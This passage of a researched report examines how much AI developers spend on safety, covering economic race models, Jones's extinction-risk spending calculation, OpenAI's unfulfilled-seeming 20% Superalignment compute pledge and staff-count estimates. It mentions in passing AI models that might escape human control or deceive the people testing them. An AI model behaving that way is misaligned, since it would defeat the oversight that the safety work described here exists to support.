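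"Ethical use" is a broad category too. A company could count its work on offensive or biased answers towards the one-third share and do very little about models that might escape human control. Nursing homes in New York can meet their minimum share partly by moving costs between departments. An AI developer would have at least as much room to do this, because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable.

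### What society should pay

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) assumed that AI will be developed and asked what share of national income a country should spend to reduce the risk of extinction.

American government agencies value preventing one death at around $10 million. On that basis, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger lies ten to twenty years away, people could reasonably pay 5–10% of their income every year to remove it completely. Since no amount of spending is likely to remove it completely, Jones adjusts for how well the money works:

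s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, δ is the chance of extinction, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. If that value is $10 million and consumption is about $56,000 a year, V is around 180. Jones suggests 0.01 as a cautious value for η and 1% for δ. The product of 0.01, 1% and 180 is 1.8%, so even cautious inputs support spending nearly 2% of GDP.

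His full model allows for diminishing returns. In the baseline, the danger arrives after ten years and carries a 1% risk of extinction. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year until the danger arrives, about 1.6 years of GDP in total, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. The table shows what happens when one assumption changes.

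| Assumption | Best spending, as a share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about 65% of runs. But in a third of all runs it was zero. This happens when the risk is small and safety work is ineffective, because even the first dollar then reduces the risk too little to be worth spending. A risk of 0.1%, with the other inputs at their baseline values, is enough to produce that result.

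This risk estimate is arguably too low. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. When he let the risk range up to 10%, average spending in his model rose to 20.7% of GDP, and the share of runs with no spending fell to 13%.

The weakest input is the effectiveness of spending. Nobody has measured how much extinction risk a billion dollars of safety research removes, so Jones assumed that spending a year's GDP would remove between 0 and 99% of the removable risk, with every value equally likely. The 8.1% average depends heavily on that assumption. His model also omits the option of reducing the risk by developing AI more slowly, which might be cheaper.

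Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, found that society should be willing to pay at least 10% of consumption every year for a guarantee of safety, even if the risk is near the low end of AI experts' estimates. Their figure is the most that society should pay for complete success, not a recommended budget for research that might fail.

Jones's calculation covers a whole country, and he does not say how governments and companies should split the spending. One percent of American GDP is roughly $290 billion a year. Reaching that would take 29 developers, each spending a third of a $30 billion research budget on safety. A developer could therefore meet Bengio's benchmark while the country stayed far below Jones's. But a third of Jones's runs favour no spending, and if those runs are right, even Bengio's benchmark is too high.

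### Why a developer would choose less

A developer has much less to lose than society does. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. A company worth $1 trillion can lose at most $1 trillion, or 0.03% of the value of those lives. If its model carries a 1% risk of extinction, the expected loss is $34 trillion in American lives and $10 billion in shareholders' investment. This is the most extreme form of the judgment-proof problem, since no court would be left to hear a claim. The managers and shareholders would die too, so they have a personal reason to be careful, but they are a tiny part of the population at risk.

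Most AI accidents would be far smaller than that, and firms in other industries have commercial reasons to prevent small accidents. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, explained in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) why these reasons may be weaker for AI. Customers will pay more for a safer product only if they can tell which one is safer, and few can judge a complex model. Testing also delays release, which loses a company revenue if the first to release a new kind of system wins most of the market.

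They thought many AI companies would prefer to be more careful if their rivals were too. In that case underfunding is a collective action problem, and a company might sincerely ask for rules that it does not follow on its own. But they warned that their analysis described a pessimistic scenario. Being first is not always an advantage, because latecomers can copy the leader and avoid its mistakes. Many people at these companies also care about more than profit.

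### A race between two teams

The best-known model of such a race is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's speed is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down. The fastest team wins, and its AI works as intended with a probability equal to the team's safety level. Otherwise, there is a disaster.

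Suppose team A has a capability of 0.9 and team B has 0.6, both know this, and each considers the other's victory as bad as a disaster. If A chooses a safety level of 0.5, its speed, which is capability minus safety, is 0.4. B can then win with a safety level just under 0.2, and it prefers a nearly 20% chance of success to certain defeat. A therefore has to lower its safety level to 0.3, which equals its lead in capability. Its speed is then 0.6, and B cannot overtake it even by taking no precautions. A wins the race, with a 70% chance of disaster.

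That result holds only because the teams are so hostile. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the teams' "enmity", which is 1 here and 0 if they do not care who wins. Suppose enmity is 0.5, so that a safe victory by A is worth half as much to B as a safe victory by B. A can then choose a safety level of 0.6, which gives it a speed of 0.3. B could overtake only by lowering its own safety level to 0.3 or less, for at most a 30% chance of the full prize. If B lets A win, it has a 60% chance of an outcome worth half the prize. That is worth at least as much on average, so B has no reason to overtake. The chance of disaster falls from 70% to 40%.

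The table shows the average chance of disaster under Armstrong and colleagues' formulas when teams' capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

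More teams make disaster more likely in every column of the table, and so does more enmity between them. Surprisingly, information about the teams' chances is also harmful. A leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead, while one that knows nothing about any team's chances, including its own, takes moderate precautions.

The percentages mean little because they depend on how much a team gains by cutting corners. If skill matters much more than precautions, the risk falls towards zero. The model also assumes that a disaster is no worse for a team than losing to a hated rival. That may be true of two hostile governments, but a company that comes second can still make money. In the model, safety means going slower, which a developer could do without spending more.

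### How much of the pressure comes from the race?

Developers have two reasons to go faster than is good for everyone. Speed may win them a commercial prize, and other people bear most of the danger. Gan (2026) tried to measure each in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

The model covers the period in which AI advances from automating the work of machine-learning engineers to surpassing human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose how much of their compute to use on making their AI more capable, while 5% always goes to safety. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower lab knows more when it reaches each dangerous step. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three.

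Gan calculates how much an extra month of delay must reduce the total danger before each lab will accept it. If the labs decided together, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points would be enough to justify the delay. A lab deciding alone counts only a third of the danger it creates, so it requires three times as much, or 0.75 points. Competition for the prize adds another 7.5 points, because each month of delay lowers the lab's chance of winning. The total is about 8.3 points, 33 times what the labs would require if they acted together.

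The labs finish in 18 months under both pressures but would take 69 months under a common rule. The table shows the effect of removing one pressure at a time.

| Pressures on the labs | Compute spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Contest and shared danger | 50% | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | 33% |
| Shared danger only | 0.33% | 12% |
| Neither, because one rule binds all labs | 0.06% | 6% |

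Removing the contest first closes 63 of the 69 percentage points between racing and a common rule, or 91% of the gap. If the other pressure is removed first, the contest accounts for 39%. The two pressures multiply each other, so there is no single correct way to divide the gap between them. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65%, which drops to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

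These figures illustrate a scenario and do not estimate real risks. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. More importantly, Gan chose the strength of the contest so that the labs would put half their compute into capability research. This method therefore attributes to competition whatever the other pressures cannot explain. If executives hurry because they think the danger is small, it would wrongly attribute their haste to competition.

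One result from Gan's model bears directly on Bengio's proposal. When every lab had to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe fell from 75% to 54%, but a common rule on speed brought it down to about 4%. The labs responded to the extra safety by raising capability research from 50% to 75% of their compute. Real developers could not go that far, because they need income from customers, whereas the model ignores that income and lets labs stop serving customers altogether. A smaller shift in the same direction is still plausible, because safer models make haste less dangerous. A required safety budget may therefore achieve less than it seems to.

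The source of the extra safety compute also matters. In his paper, Gan compares taking it from customers with taking it from capability research, which also slows development. Taking it from customers, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% but reduces the services they receive by 11.5%. Whether to take compute from capability research as well depends mainly on how much of a lab's compute that research uses and whether customers could use that compute afterwards. Gan puts the threshold at a research share of 64%. One developer's accounts for 2026 show at least 73% of its compute spending going to things other than serving paying customers, which suggests that taking compute from research would sacrifice less.

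### Why firms join a race they expect to regret

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. As in the older model, more firms means more speed, less safety and a higher chance of catastrophe. The paper also finds that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though each expects, on average, to be worse off if it succeeds.

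A simple example shows why this is rational. Suppose the prize is worth 100 to a firm, a catastrophe would cost it 300, and the winner's AI has a 40% chance of causing one. Winning is then worth 60% of 100 minus 40% of 300, or −60. A firm that stays out while a rival goes ahead has no chance of the prize but still faces the same risk of catastrophe, so its expected result is −120. Joining with an even chance of winning improves that to −90. Joining would still be the better choice even if it raised the chance of catastrophe to 45%. Every firm would prefer that nobody raced, but no firm gains by stopping alone.

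Dziuda made the same point to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work. Since a catastrophe would hurt firms whether or not they take part, she said, "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." Bueno de Mesquita added that this may explain why some AI companies ask for regulation while investing billions. A rule that binds everyone relieves each firm of the pressure to keep up. That makes such requests credible, but also weak evidence of how much a company spends on safety before the rule exists.

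Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. In a market with few firms, extra resources may improve safety, because a firm that can already keep up has resources left over for precautions. Limiting access to compute could therefore reduce safety in a concentrated industry.

### Cheaper compute

In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) model how the price of compute affects safety. Developers buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Both improve with compute, but better performance can also make a system harder to keep safe. If that effect is strong enough, cheaper compute makes identical competitors more dangerous in the model.

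Suppose performance and safety each grow with the square root of the compute spent on them, and a developer doubles both budgets, leaving safety's share unchanged. Performance rises by 41%. If each 1% rise in performance makes the system about 0.5% less safe, the odds of avoiding disaster improve by 19%. If it makes the system about 1.5% less safe, the odds worsen by 16%.

This is a serious problem for any benchmark stated as a share. A developer that actually spends a third of its research budget on safety every year could still become less safe as its budget grows. Whether it does depends on how quickly safety work gets harder as capability rises, and the model only assumes a value for that.

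Jensen and colleagues also considered subsidizing one developer's compute. A large enough subsidy makes disaster very unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the developer has plenty to spend on safety. A small subsidy can make disaster more likely by making the race closer. Governments that want to help a careful developer would therefore need to give it a large subsidy, which would create something close to a monopoly.

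### When rivals can slow down together

In the models so far, firms choose once, whereas real developers watch their rivals and can change course. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep advancing until they decide to stop for good. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, because the first to stop knows that the other will follow. If each learns only after a delay that the other has stopped, they may never stop, in which case disaster is certain. The same can happen if neither trusts the other to act rationally.

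Fudenberg and Koh's second model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), lets firms slow down and speed up again. Safety knowledge advances at a steady pace, and there is danger whenever the leading firm gets ahead of it. Suppose both firms' profits grow by 10% a year if they race, and by 5% if they keep pace with safety knowledge. Keeping pace is then better for both if racing carries a yearly chance of disaster above roughly 5%.

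Knowing this is not enough to make the firms slow down. They race when the risk is low and pace when it is high. When it is moderate, both outcomes are stable, and each firm does what it expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms lose only their own future profits in a disaster, so firms that also cared about other people would slow down more readily. Faster safety progress also favours pacing, which is an argument for public spending on safety research. However, neither firm chooses a safety budget in this model, so we cannot tell from it whether rivals would fund that research themselves.

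Both models favour openness, while Armstrong and colleagues found information harmful. The results differ because of what the firms learn and whether they can respond. A leader that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to cut precautions, while a firm that learns a rival has slowed down can more safely do the same. Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain because a firm can build a large lead before anyone reacts. Publishing what developers spend on safety would therefore probably help, but only if the figures were hard to fake.

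In *Racing to Ruin*, however, somewhat faster detection can make things worse when trust is moderate, because each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Stopping makes sense again only if detection becomes faster still.

### When competition makes products safer

Competition can also raise spending on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that provides AI to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it in a chatbot to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Both the agencies and the AI provider can pay for extra safety training.

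Tsoy found that the competing firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. His equations show why. For example, two agencies might sell similar services, each with costs of $50 per booking, where no customer would pay more than $100. If safety training cuts one agency's costs to $45 by preventing accidents, then before the price of the training, its profit rises by 36% and its rival's falls by 13%. If both agencies train, each one's profit rises by only 21% before that price. If the training costs 30% of an agency's original profit, each agency gains by paying for it whatever the other does, but when both pay, both earn less than if neither had.

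Customers benefit from the extra safety, so it is excessive only from the industry's point of view. This case is a counterexample to the idea that competition always reduces spending on safety, and it probably describes many everyday AI products well.

It is much less informative about frontier developers. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and considers only errors that more training data can reduce. In Tsoy's model, safety training never delays a product or makes it less useful, and accidents hurt the firm that caused them. Unlike the agencies, the provider may invest too little, because its fees do not capture the full benefit of a safer AI model. A frontier developer that sells access to its models is in the provider's position. Minimum safety rules raise investment in Tsoy's model, but strict ones cut profits and could drive the provider out of the market.

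### A race in the laboratory

There is very little evidence on how people behave in such a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers in a game about AI development. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Every unsafe choice raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a later study that ran the game with AI models, explains that a setback wiped out everything the player had earned, including the prize.

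Players were no more careful when the maximum chance of a setback was 90% than when it was 60%, although the researchers had predicted they would be. Players' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either. Players tended to copy their opponents, according to further analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people. In the fullest analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just made one.

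The effect in the study's title is less certain. In one version of the analysis, being ahead made players more careful, but the effect was only just statistically significant. In another version, it was not significant. The researchers looked for both patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so both need to be replicated before anyone relies on them. The game also punished only the player who took the risk, so it can show how rivals provoke each other but leaves out the harm to outsiders that makes underfunding a public problem.

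### Which assumptions decide the answer

Most of these models predict underinvestment in safety because they assume a large reward for arriving first. In Gan's model of three labs, halving the advantage of a month's lead lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. If customers switch easily to whichever AI model is best this month, an early lead may be worth little, which weakens the race. But easy switching may also mean the race never ends, so a developer that wants to stay ahead has a reason to hurry every year.

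The models also assume that firms know the risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms race when the danger is low, and a firm that wrongly believes it is low will race too. That would be an honest mistake, unlike the deliberate cuts at BP or PG&E, although competition rewards executives who believe the lower estimate. In that case, better evidence about the danger could change a developer's budget even if competition stayed the same.

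The disagreement between Tsoy and the others depends on who notices an unsafe model. Customers can leave a chatbot that they notice gives bad advice, but they are unlikely to notice whether its developer has studied how its next model might deceive the people testing it. If both kinds of economic model are right about their own subject, competition should push developers to spend freely on safety that customers can see and too little on preventing rare disasters that would mostly hurt other people. A developer's total safety budget could then reach a third of its research spending while the work that matters most to outsiders is short of staff and compute.

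## OpenAI's promise of 20 percent of its computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, promised a fifth of its computing power to research on keeping control of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Few of OpenAI's customers would ever notice this research, and it is the kind of safety work that competing developers have least reason to fund. Because OpenAI had publicly promised a specific share, people could later ask whether it had delivered.

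### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team aimed to work out within four years how to align superintelligence. Developers were aligning models mainly by having people rate the models' answers, and OpenAI expected this to fail once people could no longer judge what a model was doing. The team planned to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, test whether it was trustworthy, and then run it on a vast scale.

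The plan needed a lot of compute. Leike told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that the most promising methods, such as using AI to help people check other AI or to search a model's internal workings automatically, improve as researchers use more compute. Even good researchers could not do much of this work with few processors.

OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to research on aligning superintelligence. It called its new team for this research its main research bet, but said it expected "many teams to contribute".

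The phrase "secured to date" fixes the amount as of July 2023, so later purchases do not add to it. Leike told Wiblin that the phrase covered all the computing power OpenAI had access to or had ordered. The purpose was also fairly specific, since OpenAI described the team's work as additional to its existing efforts to make current products safe and to deal with problems such as misuse, bias and disinformation.

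The announcement gave no schedule, so OpenAI could spread the compute evenly or leave most of it until the last year. It was also unclear who would control the compute. OpenAI first promised it to "this effort" in the same sentence that introduced the new team, which suggests the team would get it. But Leike told Wiblin that summer that the compute was for the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team", and that a team skilled at running methods at scale might use much of it.

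### How much 20 percent could mean

Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, used 100 units in the first year, and then tripled its annual use every year. A fifth of the original stock is 20 units, or five units a year if spread evenly over four years. That would be 5% of all OpenAI's compute in the first year and about 0.2% in the fourth.

The Superalignment team did not know whether this was the right way to count. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that, according to someone familiar with the team's work, nobody had said whether the pledge meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1–2% for three years and the rest in the fourth. The table shows these readings and the more generous one that many outsiders assumed.

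| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of all compute, including later purchases | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 20% of the 2023 stock every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 2% |
| 5% of the 2023 stock every year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 2% of the 2023 stock for three years, then 14% | 2% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

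The most generous reading requires 40 times as much compute as either of the last two, and it is also the easiest to arrive at. Wiblin introduced his interview by saying that OpenAI would give the project over 20% of its computational resources, although he later raised the issue with Leike by passing on a listener's question about whether OpenAI was increasing its spending on more capable models much faster than its spending on alignment.

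Leike replied that the pledge should be compared with what OpenAI had spent on alignment before, and that it was far more than a threefold increase. That comparison is a fair way to judge whether a company is trying harder, but a poor way to judge whether its safety work is keeping up. If alignment gets harder as models improve, a budget fixed in 2023 will fall behind even if it was large at the time.

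### What the team received

The team lasted about ten months. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned within days of each other, and OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company. Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get compute.

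Kahn reported the details four days later, after speaking to about six people who knew the team's work. They said the team's allocation never came close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI reviewed its compute budget every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between reviews, but senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team of the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. The team still published research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had blocked its more ambitious ideas.

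Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's trouble getting compute began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then reinstated him. Sutskever had voted for the dismissal and never returned to work, so the team lost the one person with enough influence to win arguments over compute. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start. If the five are right, the safety budget depended heavily on one executive's standing in the company, and the public pledge did not protect it once he was gone.

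Nearly two years later, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported the size of the shortfall in an investigation for The New Yorker. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) dates the investigation to April 2026. According to the passage quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI #16*, four people who had worked on the team or closely with it said that it got between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team said that most of this was on OpenAI's oldest cluster, with its worst chips. If the 1–2% is a share of the number of chips, the team's share of computing power was even lower. The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

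Farrow and Marantz also reported that when Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. Leike told the reporters that the team had been "a pretty effective retention tool". OpenAI could use the pledge to attract and keep researchers as soon as it was announced, but would not have to give up the processors until later.

This evidence is good but incomplete. Kahn's sources feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, so they had little to gain by inventing a complaint. Leike also said publicly that the team had been short of compute. But the two sets of anonymous sources may overlap, and people on a disappointed team may not have known what other teams were spending on the same problem.

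The reported 1–2% is a share of all the company's compute, which was growing, while the pledge was a fifth of the 2023 stock. If the pledged compute were spread evenly, at five units a year, the team's share would fall to 2% once OpenAI's compute had grown to 2.5 times the 2023 stock, and to 1% once it had grown to five times. The reported share is therefore far below a fifth of the 2023 stock, but by the time the team closed, it might not have been far below the team's share under an even spread.

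### Little new evidence from the Musk trial

Elon Musk, another co-founder, sued OpenAI for abandoning its charitable mission, and the case went to trial in the spring of 2026. Little about the pledge came out at the trial, which might otherwise have settled the matter. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that "this is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to the Jamaica Gleaner (2026).

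Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified that the company shifted from research towards commercial products while she was there. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), OpenAI's side asked her in cross-examination whether developing AI required massive amounts of compute. She agreed that commercial products did, but said the mission did not necessarily require it. Her answer concerned compute in general, and she gave no figure for the Superalignment team.

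The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). The jury did not have to decide whether OpenAI had kept its 20% promise, so the verdict is almost no evidence either way.

### OpenAI's answer to the senators

In a July 2024 letter, five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to safety research (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). If so, they asked what steps it was taking, and if not, what the real percentage was.

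According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024), Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would continue to uphold its promise. He described the promise as 20% for safety-related research over multiple years and said OpenAI had always meant it to cover safety efforts across the company, not one team. He did not say how much compute OpenAI had used for these efforts so far.

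Altman went further the next day in a post on X, which NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* reproduces. He wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company", and presented this as what the company had said the previous July. But he left out that the July promise covered only compute secured by then, so a reader could easily take him to mean a fifth of all the compute OpenAI owned. He also replaced superintelligence alignment with safety in general.

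### Was the pledge broken?

OpenAI's account is partly right. The company wrote in 2023 that many teams would contribute, and Leike explained the pledge the same way before anyone was arguing about it. Compute that other teams spent on aligning superintelligence should therefore count towards the 20%.

Ordinary product safety should not count toward the 20 percent, because OpenAI had listed it separately as work it was already doing. By 2024, Kwon and Altman were describing a broader promise that would be much easier to keep. A company with hundreds of millions of users has to spend heavily on detecting abuse and blocking harmful answers whether or not it studies superintelligence, and under the new description all of that work could count.

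Nobody can yet show that OpenAI broke the promise as it was written, because the four years run until July 2027. If compute has tripled every year, OpenAI could have left all 20 units until the final year and would still need less than 1% of that year's compute to deliver them. It may well have delivered them already. This defends OpenAI's honesty better than its safety budget, because at that growth rate a promise that sounded like a fifth of the company's resources would have used about half a percent of its compute over the whole period.

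OpenAI's conduct while the team existed is harder to defend. It had told the public that superintelligence could lead to human extinction and might arrive within the decade, and that nobody knew how to control it. It then gave its main team on the problem a small share of its compute and repeatedly refused requests for more. If Murati did say that the commitment had never been realistic, at least one senior executive was not treating it as binding, which is hard to reconcile with Kwon's assurance. The pledge was vague from the start, OpenAI did not act on its evident purpose while the team existed, and Kwon and Altman then reinterpreted it.

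Whether this was deliberate underfunding is less clear. The refusals resemble those at PG&E, where managers turned down engineers' requests for pipeline inspections. But PG&E's engineers had estimated the least they needed to meet a federal deadline, while OpenAI published no calculation behind the 20%. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also had a substantive argument for their approach. After Leike resigned, they called for rigorous testing and "a very tight feedback loop", which Kahn took to mean more work on models under development and less on theories about future ones.

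Some safety researchers would agree with that. But executives who believed it in 2023 could have promised less, and those who came to believe it later could have withdrawn the pledge and explained why. Instead they left the pledge in place and refused the team's requests. There is strong evidence that executives knowingly gave the team much less than they had led it to expect, but weaker evidence that they underfunded safety across the whole company, because outsiders do not know what the other teams received.

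### Where the safety teams went

After closing the Superalignment team, OpenAI said it had moved the researchers into its broader research arm, according to Holmes in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*. OpenAI closed the AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of human-level AI, in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. The head of the Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes, left that role in July 2024, and his successor later left it too. By then OpenAI had spread preparedness work across several teams, according to a spokesperson cited in *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*.

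OpenAI created a Mission Alignment team in September 2024 and disbanded it in early 2026, moving its seven employees elsewhere and making its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The team's job was to promote the company's mission, and seven people could not have replaced Superalignment, a research team of 25, so its closure matters less for the safety budget than was suggested by headlines and by news reports calling it Superalignment's successor.

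The changes in senior management matter more. In March 2026, Altman gave up direct oversight of the safety and security teams to focus on raising capital, supply chains and data centres, according to The Information. In July, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left. TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* counts this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI has merged safety into research. A month later, OpenAI denied a report that it had also disbanded the Preparedness team.

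Chen argued that safety staff who work inside research can influence a model from the beginning, when it is easier to change, rather than only just before launch. He has a point, since a separate team can write warnings that nobody building the model reads. Critics reply that safety staff have less power to delay a launch when their boss also runs the research. Holmstrom and Milgrom's work on incentives partly supports the critics, since a new model's performance is easier to measure than its safety.

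Reorganisation also makes it harder to measure how much computing power goes to safety. While the Superalignment team existed, OpenAI could add up the processors the team used. Once its members had joined other research teams, OpenAI would have to decide how much of each experiment's computing power to count as safety, and it could raise its reported safety share by counting more of it, without running any more experiments.

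### Why no outsider could check

The shortfall became public only because employees left OpenAI and talked about it. Until May 2024, they could have lost their shares for doing so. Kahn reported that departing employees had to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI or even acknowledge that the clause existed, and that the company could take back their shares if they broke it. Those who refused to sign were told they would lose the shares anyway. Altman said he had not known about the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it and that the company was changing its paperwork.

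Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to OpenAI that its agreements might be stopping employees from taking concerns to regulators. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned, told Fortune (2024) that there was also a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI. Outsiders therefore had trouble learning about the budget from the employees who knew most about it.

Outsiders could not check OpenAI's pledge from published figures. An auditor would need to know how much compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, including compute it had ordered, and how much it had since used on superintelligence alignment. OpenAI has published neither number. The senators could ask for a percentage, but their letter did not compel the company to give one. California's regulator, by contrast, could order an audit of PG&E's accounts.

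OpenAI should have some of the records for such an audit. The company set compute budgets every quarter and decided on requests for extra capacity in between, so an auditor should be able to compare what the Superalignment team asked for with what it got. The rest of the 20% would be harder to trace, because OpenAI would first have to say which of its other teams' experiments counted as work on superintelligence and which were ordinary product development.

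## Estimates of what AI developers spend on safety

Frontier developers do not routinely publish dollar figures for their safety spending. OpenAI's promise of 20 percent of its computing power was unusual in naming a share, and outsiders could not check it. Journalists and researchers have therefore estimated safety budgets from things they can count, such as staff, publications and the days a company allows for testing a model. In September 2026, Anthropic published its own figure for safety compute.

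Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also no longer disclose dataset sizes or training times for several of their largest systems. Outsiders can still estimate the compute used to train a model, but they can't infer from it how much went to safety.

### Counting the staff

In early 2026 a Bloomberg Opinion columnist asked the main AI companies how many people they employed on safety. They declined to say, so the columnist asked Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, to estimate the number. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. It identified 373 people working full time on safety, about 3.4% of the companies' more than 11,000 employees. Anthropic employed 119 of them, nearly a third.

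Glass.ai defined safety work broadly, to include security and protecting users' mental health as well as alignment. It also counted fellows on temporary contracts and people who had taken part in bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Some of these people were probably not full-time employees. But many researchers at these companies have titles such as "member of technical staff" and say little in public about what they do, so the search must have missed some of them.

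OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low, but none offered a better number. Anthropic said that safety was part of the work of all its key teams and that 119 "materially understates" how many people work mainly on reducing risks from advanced AI. This is plausible, because an engineer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests may work on a product team and be missed by a search for safety staff. But a company with hardly any safety staff could give the same reply, and only the company can show whether it is true.

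Glass.ai's count would have to be far too low for these companies to be near the one-third benchmark that Bengio and colleagues proposed. A third of 11,000 employees is about 3,700 people, ten times the number Glass.ai found. But the benchmark applies only to research and development, and the 11,000 include salespeople and lawyers. If only half the employees work in research, the companies would need about 1,800 safety staff to meet it, still five times the count.

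A company could answer the objection about mixed teams by recording how its researchers spend their time. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a summary of proposed measures of how far AI is automating AI research, lists this among the things companies could track. An engineer who spends one day a week on safety would then count as a fifth of a full-time safety employee, though someone would still have to decide which work counts as safety.

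### Counting the publications

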